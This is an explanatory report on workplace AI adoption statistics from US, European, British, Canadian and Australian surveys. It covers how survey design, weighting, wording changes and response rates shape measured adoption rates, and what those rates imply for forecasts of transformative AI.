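# Workplace AI adoption statistics as evidence about AI timelines

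## What do AI adoption statistics measure, and why might they bear on timelines?

AI adoption statistics estimate how much artificial intelligence is used in paid work. Statistical agencies, central banks, academic economists and software companies publish them, most often as an adoption rate. This is the share of firms or workers that used AI at all in a stated period, according to surveys or other records. Economists want these figures to study productivity and jobs. Some AI forecasters also treat the pace of adoption as evidence of how soon AI will transform the economy, but they disagree about whether it suggests an earlier or later date.

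*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, gives three figures for the United States at the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content; a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) is one example.

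All three figures can be true because they measure different things. The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Census Bureau asks employer businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Every firm counts equally, whatever its size. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly academic survey of adults aged 18 to 64, whose core question is whether they use generative AI for their job. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Atlanta Fed sends to senior executives. In November 2025 it asked about seven technologies, including text generation, robotics and autonomous vehicles; for LLMs alone the figure is 54%. Allen treats the SBU estimate as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work, which is very different from how many use them.

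### From capability to economic effect

An adoption rate measures a small part of a longer process. First, a model becomes able to do a task. A company then offers that ability in a product, and a firm or a worker tries the product and begins to use it regularly. The firm reorganises work around the tool, and eventually the economy produces more, or produces the same amount with fewer hours of labour.

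In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a similar path in four stages (capabilities, products, early adoption, adaptation) and pairs each with its own kind of evidence. The table follows that pairing but splits the later stages more finely, because the figures differ for trying a tool, relying on it and rebuilding a job around it.

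| Link in the chain | Statistics that cover it |
|---|---|
| A model can do a task | Benchmarks and other capability tests |
| A product offers it | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the product |
| A firm or worker tries it | Surveys of firms and workers; payment records |
| Use becomes regular | Survey questions on frequency and hours; usage indices, built from records of AI conversations or of programmatic calls to a model |
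| The firm reorganises work | Survey questions on business functions, tasks, staffing and investment |
| Output changes | Productivity and output statistics; company accounts; executives' own estimates |

A firm can stop at any of these points. Narayanan's example for the first gap is the bar exam, which AI can pass, although lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Later in the sequence, buying AI and using it are separate steps. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9% and specifies that it covers businesses that buy through Ramp, a spending platform. Such records would not count a company that relies on free tools as a user, but they would count one that pays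 for subscriptions its staff rarely open.

A firm's "AI use" can mean use in its business functions or use by its workers for their tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on a BTOS supplement that asked about the two separately. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for work-related tasks in 23% of firms. Some workers had evidently started using AI without their employer formally adopting it. Other firms used AI in a business function but had no workers using it for tasks.

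The same paper suggests that most adopters had not gone far in reorganising work. It found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, and 66% of users relied on it solely to augment tasks, not to take them over. A count of users leaves this out. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* makes the point for the labour market, where a technology's effect on wages and employment depends on which tasks it can take over as well as on how many people have adopted it.

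Surveys of firms have found that AI use is much more common than reported economic effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no impact on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. In a later McKinsey survey, summarised by Benaich, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation in mid-2026, and 37% credited AI with some positive effect on earnings. The earnings figure relies on respondents' own attribution and does not measure what earnings would have been without AI.

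Slow adoption can result from limited AI capability, but it could also delay improvements in capability. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which would mean that products have to reach users before developers can improve them. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

### Margins and weights

Economists call the spread of a technology across firms, workers and tasks its diffusion, and they measure it on two margins. The extensive margin, which adoption rates measure, is how many firms or workers use AI at all. The intensive margin is how much those firms or workers use it, in frequency, hours or number of tasks. Adoption rates can be firm-weighted, counting every firm equally, or employment-weighted, counting each firm in proportion to its number of employees.

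These choices can greatly change the measured adoption rate, as an imaginary economy of ten firms and 100 workers shows. One firm employs 73 people and the other nine employ three each. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI.

- The firm-weighted rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%.
- The employment-weighted rate is (73 + 3) out of 100, or 76%.
- Suppose that 37 people at the large firm use AI, along with two at the small adopter and two more, on their own initiative, at firms that report no use. The worker rate is then 41%.

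These are close to the three American figures, and the firm sizes are more realistic than they look. By Allen's count, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms and provide 26.6% of employment, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56.2%. But weighting cannot fully explain the real gap. When the Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment, the 18% rose to 32%, still far below 78%, so differences in the questions and in who answers them must matter too.

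If 12 of the 41 users spend an hour a day with AI and the other 29 spend an hour a week, then over a five-day, 40-hour week they use AI for 89 of the economy's 4,000 work hours, or a little over 2%. If all 41 users then moved to two hours a day, the total would rise to 410 hours, about 10%, but none of the three adoption rates would change. Conversely, if many more people began using a chatbot once a month, the worker rate would rise but total hours of AI use would barely change.

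These assumptions are fairly close to the evidence. In the November 2025 RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI at all, and 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Narayanan compares a figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI with an estimate that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The share of work hours is the better starting point for estimating how much of the economy's work involves AI.

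### Transformative AI and timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some writers use the term for AI that is able to bring about such a change, and others use it for the change itself.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives two definitions of transformative AI. The first is based on effect and requires AI to bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. The second is more detailed and based mostly on ability. AI systems meet it, for instance, if they can perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. They could meet that condition even if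 no employer used them. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the second definition would quite likely meet the first, but noted that neither strictly implies the other.

Later usage remains divided over whether to define transformative AI by its effects or its capabilities. *Transformative AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the term by effects, and contrasts it with "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which refer to capabilities. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal also define it by effects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they require AI to raise the growth of total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical rate. The research group Epoch AI instead defined it by capability, as AI that "if deployed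 widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution" (quoted in *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*). A system could meet Epoch's definition as soon as its developers finish it, but could take years longer to meet the economists' definition, because the growth has to happen first.

In this literature, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually give only one or two points on that distribution. Karnofsky, for example, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. One survey he discusses asked AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

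The milestone matters as much as the date. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to a long forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, puts the question as how likely the *development* of transformative AI is by a given year, and development can be complete well before the economy looks any different. The interval between AI being able to do a kind of work and its wide use for that work is the diffusion lag. In the simplest case,

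date of the effect = date of the ability + diffusion lag.

Two forecasters may both expect AI to be able to do most paid work in 2032 and the economy to need 15 years to absorb it. If one dates transformative AI from when it has that ability and the other from when the economy has absorbed it, they will answer 2032 and 2047 despite expecting the same events.

### Able models, few adopters

Evidence from the two ends of the chain now looks hard to reconcile. On the capability side, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, rates each model by the length of task it can handle. METR establishes how long a human expert needs for each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating that time to the model's success rate. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts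 success half the time. In May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours, or two full working days, were unreliable because its set of tasks could no longer measure them adequately.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again covers public models, which any firm can buy. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

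Adoption has grown much more slowly. The consultancy Kent Applied tracks the Census figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which shows that 17.3% of US employer businesses used AI in the first half of November 2025 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. In late 2025, about a tenth of respondents said they did not know whether they used it. If that share has held, roughly two-thirds of American firms still report no AI use. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found a rate of 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, and between 21 and 24% in every size class below 50.

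The statistics may be misleading, because surveys miss much AI use or capability tests overstate what models can do. Or the statistics may be roughly right, and organisations may be slow to adopt a tool that could already do a good part of their work. A third possibility is that models still lack abilities that most jobs require and that self-contained software tasks do not test. Each explanation has different implications for timelines. Low adoption would be evidence about when transformative AI will exist if models lack these abilities, but mainly about the diffusion lag if organisations are slow.

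## What does the US Census Bureau's business survey show?

Most claims that few American firms use AI are based on the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The reliability of its latest figure, 25%, depends on which businesses respond and exactly what the Bureau asks them. The Bureau has changed its question twice since November 2025.

### How the Bureau runs the survey

Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks for a year. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) gives an average completion time of nine minutes. Most questions are about ordinary business conditions such as revenue, employment, hours and demand.

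The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) defines the target population as nearly every US business with employees and receipts of at least $1,000. The survey excludes farms, public administration, religious organisations, railroads, the Postal Service, a few kinds of financial vehicle, and self-employed people without staff. The rate therefore doesn't reflect AI use by freelance translators or city governments, for example.

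The survey is voluntary, and most businesses do not answer. A poster by Census researchers on the results of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a response rate of around 10% for the 12 weeks to early February 2026, when about 117,000 businesses replied. That is roughly 19,500 replies per two-week wave, which is plenty for a national estimate. If the replies were a simple random sample, an estimate of 25% would have a margin of error of only about half a percentage point at 90% confidence.

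The survey's estimates are less precise for large firms. The Bureau selects the same percentage of businesses in each combination of state and sector and does not oversample big ones. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms, so they would supply about 175 of the 19,500 replies if they answered as often as other firms. With so few replies, chance could move an adoption rate of 40% by about six points in either direction, so analysts usually average several waves before comparing firms of different sizes.

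The low response rate is a more serious worry than sampling error. To compensate, the Census Bureau gives extra weight to the businesses that reply. It first groups the sampled businesses by state and size class (up to four employees, five to 19, and 20 or more). If one in ten of the smallest sampled businesses in Ohio replied, each of those replies would count for ten. It then adjusts the weights in the same way by sector and size class, so that the weighted replies resemble the full sample in state, sector and size.

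Respondents may still differ from the wider business population in other ways. Two plumbing firms of the same size in the same state get the same weight, even if one replied because its owner is comfortable with online forms. Such an owner may also be more likely to use AI. Suppose that 25% of respondents use AI. The true rate would be 16% if only 15% of the businesses that did not reply use it, and 34% if 35% of them do. The Bureau warns that its standard errors measure sampling variability but not systematic bias, and the survey's data can't show whether such a bias raises or lowers the estimate. The bias would distort the trend less than the level if the same kinds of business keep replying.

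Respondents can also answer that they do not know whether the business used AI, and about a tenth did so in late 2025. The Bureau includes these answers in the denominator when it calculates the rate. Kent Applied reports that in health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses said yes and 63.0% said no for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, which leaves about 9% unsure. If a tenth of all respondents are still unsure, excluding them would raise the national rate from 25% to about 28%, and counting them all as users would raise it to 35%.

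### Changes of question

Before adding AI to the BTOS, the Census Bureau had first measured AI-related technology in the 2018 Annual Business Survey, in which firms answered questions about 2017, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis presentation (BEA, 2024). The 2019 survey had a module on automation, the 2020 survey had a single question about AI in innovation, and the 2021 survey returned to the digital technology module.

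*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 2018 round, which covered 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18%.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that only 3.7% of businesses said they used AI when the Bureau first asked about it in the BTOS, in September 2023. That share was no higher, and perhaps lower, than the Annual Business Survey's figure for 2017, even though ChatGPT had been out for almost a year. This more likely reflects differences between the surveys than a lack of growth in AI use. The Annual Business Survey named particular technologies, some of which a manager might not think of as AI, while the BTOS question covered only the previous two weeks.

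The BTOS question has since had three wordings, all of them about the last two weeks.

| What the Bureau asks about | When it collected the answers | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to early October 2025 | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any business function | From 19 October 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

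In the original series, growth seems to have picked up well before the Bureau changed the question. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two straight lines to the series and finds that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg estimated that date from the data and describes the break as exploratory. The Bureau had also switched to a new sample on 12 August 2024, which might explain the break. But a new set of businesses would be more likely to cause a one-off jump than a lasting change of slope, so the acceleration is probably real even if its exact date is doubtful.

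The Bureau changed the question in November 2025 because test interviews had exposed a problem with it. The Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) mentions two rounds of interviews, which ended on 20 June 2025. According to the findings quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no but later in the interview described AI uses not directly connected to production.

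Ramp, which publishes a rival measure, calls this undercounting, which is fair if the aim is to find out whether a business uses AI at all. But the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the narrower original question was meant to cover AI's part in producing goods or services, as distinct from simple tasks like drafting emails. A builder who used a chatbot only to write to customers could correctly have answered no in September 2025 and yes in November without changing how they used AI.

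No wave used both wordings, so the two series cannot be linked directly. A federal shutdown also stopped collection from 6 October to 16 November 2025, but even at Poleg's faster rate of 4.4 points a year, six weeks of growth would add only half a point. The change of wording therefore probably accounts for nearly all of the jump of about seven points between the last result under the old wording and the first under the new.

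Multiplying the old figures by a constant would not make them comparable with the new ones either, because the jump differed by firm size. Willison puts the rate for firms with 250 or more employees at around 12% in September 2025 under the old wording and around 30% by February 2026 under the new one. That is a 2.5-fold increase, while the national rate did not quite double. Large firms have more departments that don't produce anything for sale, such as human resources and legal, so it makes sense that the broader question would affect them more.

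The most recent change is in official terminology, not measurement. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026, after a White House summit with technology executives. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. For now, SI includes everything federal law already defines as AI. The order also starts work on a new legal definition, so the Bureau may have to revise its question again.

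Respondents do not see the legal definition, and the new name could make some of them less likely to report use. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write product descriptions may hesitate to call it super intelligence, although the question does explain that SI used to be called AI. The Bureau also replaced the question's examples at the same time. In the versions Willison quotes, the earlier question listed technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one lists uses, including data analysis, customer service, pricing, and "generative SI" for marketing, product design or coding. The new examples could remind respondents to count tools they would otherwise have forgotten. The new name may therefore lower the reported rate while the new examples raise it, so a stable rate would not prove that neither change had an effect.

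### Growth from November 2025 to November 2026

Over the 24 waves that used the business-functions wording, reported AI use rose clearly, from 17.3% on 16 November 2025 to 24.6% on 4 October 2026 in Kent Applied's list. Kent Applied dates each wave by the last day of the fortnight it covers, while the Bureau's article uses the day collection ended, two weeks later. The Bureau's figure of 19.8% for 3 May 2026 is therefore the same result that Kent Applied lists under 19 April.

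Single waves can mislead because each comes from a different panel. In early February 2026, the reported rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, the largest fall in the series, but the panel surveyed in that wave seems to contain somewhat fewer AI users than the others. The same panel had produced the opening figure of 17.3%, and its next result, 19.5% in the spring, was again lower than the results just before and after it. Averaging the six panels in each 12-week round removes such differences.

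| Two-week periods ending | Average of six waves | Change from previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 8 February to 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | +1.0 points |
| 3 May to 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | +1.9 points |
| 26 July to 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | +2.5 points |

The Bureau surveyed the same six panels in each of the first three rounds, and all six reported a higher rate each time it returned, so the rise is not a statistical accident. Growth also sped up with every round. An increase of 1.0 points in 12 weeks equals four to five points a year, and an increase of 2.5 points equals about 11.

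The last increase in the table, over the summer, is less certain because it compares two different sets of businesses. The Census Bureau scheduled the old sample to end on 26 July 2026 and a new one to replace it. The change caused no obvious jump, with 21.5% in the old sample's final wave and 21.8% in the new sample's first, but a small part of the summer increase could reflect which businesses were in each sample.

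The first results under the "Super Intelligence" wording help show whether the new name changed the answers, because they come from panels in the new sample that had already answered once. The first of these panels rose from 21.8% in late July to 24.2% in mid-October, and the next rose from 22.4% in early August to 25.0% on 1 November. Those increases of 2.4 and 2.6 points over 12 weeks almost exactly match the pace of the previous round. The simplest reading is that growth continued and the new name made little difference. But two waves cannot rule out an effect of about a point in either direction, so the series should still have a break at that date.

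Results for a single sector are noisier. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but the new wording may not explain the drop. The 27.6% was the sector's highest figure up to then, almost three points above the previous wave. Twelve weeks earlier, the panel that reported 24.6% had reported 23.5%.

### Firm size and sector

Willison calculated six-survey averages for seven size classes, up to 4 October 2026.

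| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The Census researchers describe this pattern as J-shaped. Adoption dips slightly after the smallest class and then climbs steadily with size. One plausible reason for the dip is that in a business of two or three people, the owner who fills in the form knows about nearly all the AI use. Adoption differs little among firms with fewer than 50 employees, which make up 95% of American firms. The national rate is therefore close to a small-business rate. If every firm with 250 or more employees adopted AI, the national rate would rise by only about half a percentage point.

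AI adoption grew first among larger firms. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Census Bureau found a statistically significant increase among firms with at least 20 employees, but no significant increase among smaller ones. At that time, fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI. By October, the six-survey average for these firms had reached 23.3%. Small firms must have accounted for most of the national increase over the summer, because there are too few large firms to have produced it.

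Differences between sectors are wider than those between most size classes. In the survey wave ending 3 May 2026, the rate of AI use was 39.7% in Information (which includes publishing, software and telecommunications) and 33.9% in Finance and Insurance, against 19.8% nationally. It was around 14% in Retail Trade, and manufacturing and wholesale trade also lagged. Rates can also vary widely within a sector. Kent Applied notes that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other ambulatory care.

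Neither Information nor Finance and Insurance showed a statistically significant change between December and May. This is weak evidence that the leading sectors were approaching a ceiling at 35 or 40%, because each sector supplies only a fraction of the replies in a wave, and an increase of a few points could easily go undetected.

The sector figures also omit some of the country's biggest companies. The Census Bureau includes businesses that operate in more than one sector in the national total but not in any sector total. For example, a retailer that also runs a large cloud-computing business would not appear in either Retail Trade or Information. Since diversified firms tend to be large, and large firms use AI more, the published sector rates may be somewhat too low.

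### The AI supplement

From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Bureau added extra AI questions to the survey and put them to all six panels. The roughly 117,000 replies give a more detailed picture than any single wave can. The 18% adoption rate and the employment-weighted rate of 32% both come from these replies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports much higher rates among very large firms in Information, Professional Services and Finance, where 50 to 60% used AI (60 to 70% weighted by employment).

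In the same paper, weighting by employment raises the share of firms where workers used AI for their tasks from 23% to 41%. The worker rate in the RPS is also 41%, but the two figures measure different things, because the Census figure counts every employee of these firms, including those who never use AI.

The supplement listed 15 business functions. Among the firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Firms were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing, according to the researchers' poster. Because 18% of firms had adopted AI, these shares mean that roughly 9% of all American employer businesses used it in sales and marketing in the winter of 2025–26, and about 7% in information technology.

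This ranking helps to explain why the 2025 change of wording had such a large effect. The old question asked about production, where AI was least common. Most adopters were using AI to find customers, plan, or run their computer systems, and many would not have described that as producing goods or services. The jump in the series reflects real AI use that the earlier figures largely left out. This use may not matter much for the wider economy, because a firm can write its advertisements with AI while making and delivering its products exactly as before.

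The Bureau also asked how AI had affected each business's total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers with those from an earlier supplement, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024. In that supplement, 2.8% reported an increase because of AI, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the shares were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. Employment effects became slightly rarer among businesses using AI even as the number of those businesses grew. The broader definition may have contributed by adding firms that use AI only for minor office work.

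*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds in its regressions that firms were more likely to report employment decreases if they used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations around it. After accounting for those two factors, the paper finds no significant link between how extensively workers used AI for their tasks and staff reductions. These are correlations within a single survey, and a firm that was already cutting costs might both adopt AI widely and reduce staff.

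## What do official surveys in other countries show?

No other country's survey is exactly comparable to the one behind the Census Bureau's 25%. Some statistical agencies show firms a list of AI technologies, while others ask only whether firms use AI to produce goods and services. Some ask about current use and others about the past year, and the EU leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. The latest rates range from 19% in Canada to 35% among British firms with at least ten employees, and differences in survey design could explain much of that range.

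### The European Union

The largest survey is the EU's annual survey of information and communication technology (ICT) in enterprises. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates it, and national agencies carry it out in the 27 member states and five other countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. In early 2025 the agencies surveyed 157,000 firms with at least ten employees, excluding those in farming, mining, finance and public services. Eurostat wants the respondent to be someone with major responsibility for ICT decisions or, in smaller firms, the owner or managing director. It specifically does not want answers from anyone who only handles the accounts. The Census Bureau doesn't specify who should fill in the BTOS.

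Respondents tick every AI technology that their firm uses from a list of eight:

- analysis of written language
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or programming code
- image recognition
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones
- generation of pictures, video or sound

A firm counts as an adopter if it ticks any item on the list, whatever it uses the technology for. An office whose only AI is dictation software therefore counts the same as a factory full of autonomous robots. A list reminds people of tools they might not think of as AI, but it goes out of date. Eurostat added the last item only in 2025, so before then a firm that used AI only to make pictures or videos could count as a non-adopter.

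The EU adoption rate was about 8% in both 2021 and 2023. It then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 19.95% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The 2025 increase of 6.5 percentage points was about one point larger than the 2024 increase. The longer list could explain that difference by itself if 1% of firms used AI only to generate pictures, video or sound. The change of list cannot explain the rise between 2023 and 2024, so European adoption did speed up around then.

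Business AI adoption varies widely within the EU. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists the highest rates as Denmark (42%), Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%), and the lowest as Romania (5.2%), Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%). Denmark's rate is about eight times Romania's, whereas the rate among the largest American firms is only about twice that among small ones. Bick and colleagues find that rates tend to be higher in richer countries and in countries whose firms score well in an international survey of management practices. They also find that the early leaders have tended to pull further ahead since 2023.

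In Europe, too, large firms are more likely to use AI than smaller ones. *AI on the rise among European businesses* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) reports that companies with 250 or more employees had higher adoption rates than smaller ones in the 2024 survey round. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, finds that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country it covers.

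Eurostat published the 2025 results in December 2025, but national agencies collected the data in the first quarter of that year. As of early December 2026, the newest EU rate therefore describes firms as they were more than a year and a half ago. If adoption had kept growing by 6.5 points a year, it would now be a little over 30%.

A newer European figure measures something broader than AI use, so it does not settle the matter. In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management means digital systems that help managers with tasks such as scheduling or monitoring performance, and these systems only sometimes use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that most of the firms using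 these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

In the EU survey, 35% of the firms that used AI used it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, 23% in accounting and 21% in production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Marketing and sales was also the most common use in the Census Bureau's AI supplement. A fifth of EU firms used AI, and about a fifth of those used it in production, so only about 4% of all EU firms used it to produce goods or services.

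### The United Kingdom

Britain has two official surveys. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about AI in a voluntary survey of business conditions that it runs every two weeks. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm uses at least one technology from a list, much as Eurostat does. The survey excludes several sectors, including farming, finance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education.

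ONS reports a 26.7% response rate for June 2026, well above the BTOS's roughly 10%. Its bulletin gives 38,637 as the number of businesses that responded, but this is more likely the number ONS approached, which would mean about 10,300 replies.

Among UK firms with ten or more employees, the AI adoption rate rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. The rate was 49% among firms with 250 or more employees and 28% among those with fewer than ten. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) often leaves the smallest firms out of its headline results because each of their replies is weighted so heavily that a few can distort the total.

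Only 18% of firms with ten or more employees, about half of the adopters, reported using large language models. Some of the same firms were among the 16% that used AI to create visual content and the 12% that used machine learning to process data. The average adopter used 1.6 of the listed technologies, up from 1.4 in 2023. British growth has therefore come mainly from firms adopting AI for the first time, since existing users have added few new types of AI.

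The government's own survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32% of all businesses and 52% of larger firms used at least one AI technology. The overall rate was 16% in the first round, which ran from February to May 2025 according to Technopolis Group, one of the contractors.

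The two surveys show roughly similar levels of adoption but different growth. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025) put the rate for businesses of all sizes at 23% in late September 2025, three percentage points higher than in June, and the January 2026 edition put it at 25% in late December. By June 2026 the overall rate must have been close to the 28% for firms with fewer than ten employees, because most British businesses are that small.

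| | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government survey | 16% (February to May) | 32% (January to April) | 16 points |
| ONS, all sizes | 20% (June) | about 28 or 29% (June) | 8 or 9 points |

The government's estimate was about four points below the ONS figure in the first year and, allowing for growth between December and June, about five points above it in the second. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. With 3,500 interviews, a simple random sample would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points at 95% confidence, and even double that would be smaller than either gap. A steady difference between telephone and written surveys can't explain the reversal either, because it would shift the government's figure in the same direction both years.

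The ONS series is the safer guide to the trend. The ONS has asked about AI repeatedly since 2023 and found a fairly smooth rise. The claim that British adoption doubled in a year depends on only two rounds of interviews, either of which could have included an unusual mix of firms.

### Canada and Australia

Statistics Canada asks businesses with employees whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. Its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% had done so in the survey run between 1 April and 6 May 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in 2024. The agency approached 21,105 businesses online and received 9,251 replies, a response rate of about 44%. This should make the Canadian estimate less vulnerable than the American one to differences between firms that answer and firms that do not.

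Because the Canadian question covers 12 months, the rate is slower to fall when firms stop using AI. A firm that tried AI in the summer of 2025 and gave it up would still count in April 2026, although it would answer no to a question about the last two weeks. The question's reference to goods and services lowers the rate by excluding firms that use AI only for internal administration.

Canadian adopters also reported what kinds of AI they used. Data analytics was the most common at 36.6%, followed by text analytics at 34.5% and virtual agents or chatbots at 28.2%. Only 24.8% chose large language models, which would be less than 5% of all Canadian businesses. This probably understates the use of large language models, because a manager who pastes customer reviews into ChatGPT could reasonably choose any of four survey options: text analytics, chatbots, natural language processing or large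 language models. The breakdown by technology is therefore less reliable than the overall adoption figure.

Australia's government tracks small and medium-sized businesses monthly and classifies those that use AI by how extensively they use it. *AI adoption insights* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, found that limited, one-off use was declining, while use across several parts of the business had reached its highest level in seven months. The data cover a short period and are better evidence of how adopters' use changes than of how many firms adopt AI.

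### Which rates are comparable?

| Survey | Who is asked, and smallest firm | Period | What counts as use | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enterprise survey | ICT decision-makers; ten employees | Now | Any of eight listed technologies, for any purpose | 20.0% (early 2025) |
| ONS business survey | Businesses of all sizes, with separate results for ten or more employees | Now | Any technology on a list | 35% with ten or more employees, 28% below that (June 2026) |
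| UK government survey | A representative sample of businesses, by telephone | Now | At least one AI technology | 32% (January to April 2026) |
| Statistics Canada | Businesses with at least one employee, online | Last 12 months | AI in producing goods or delivering services | 19.2% (April to May 2026) |
| BTOS, United States | Businesses with at least one employee | Last two weeks | AI (now called SI) in any business function | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |

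The EU rate and the ONS rate for firms with ten or more employees are the most comparable, since both are based on lists of technologies and cover current use. But comparing the EU's 20% with Britain's 35% would exaggerate Britain's lead, because the British figure is more than a year newer. The ONS rate for businesses of all sizes was 20% in June 2025, and in the latest data firms with ten or more employees are above the average for all sizes. In June 2025, Britain was probably level with or somewhat ahead of the EU average, and behind the Nordic countries.

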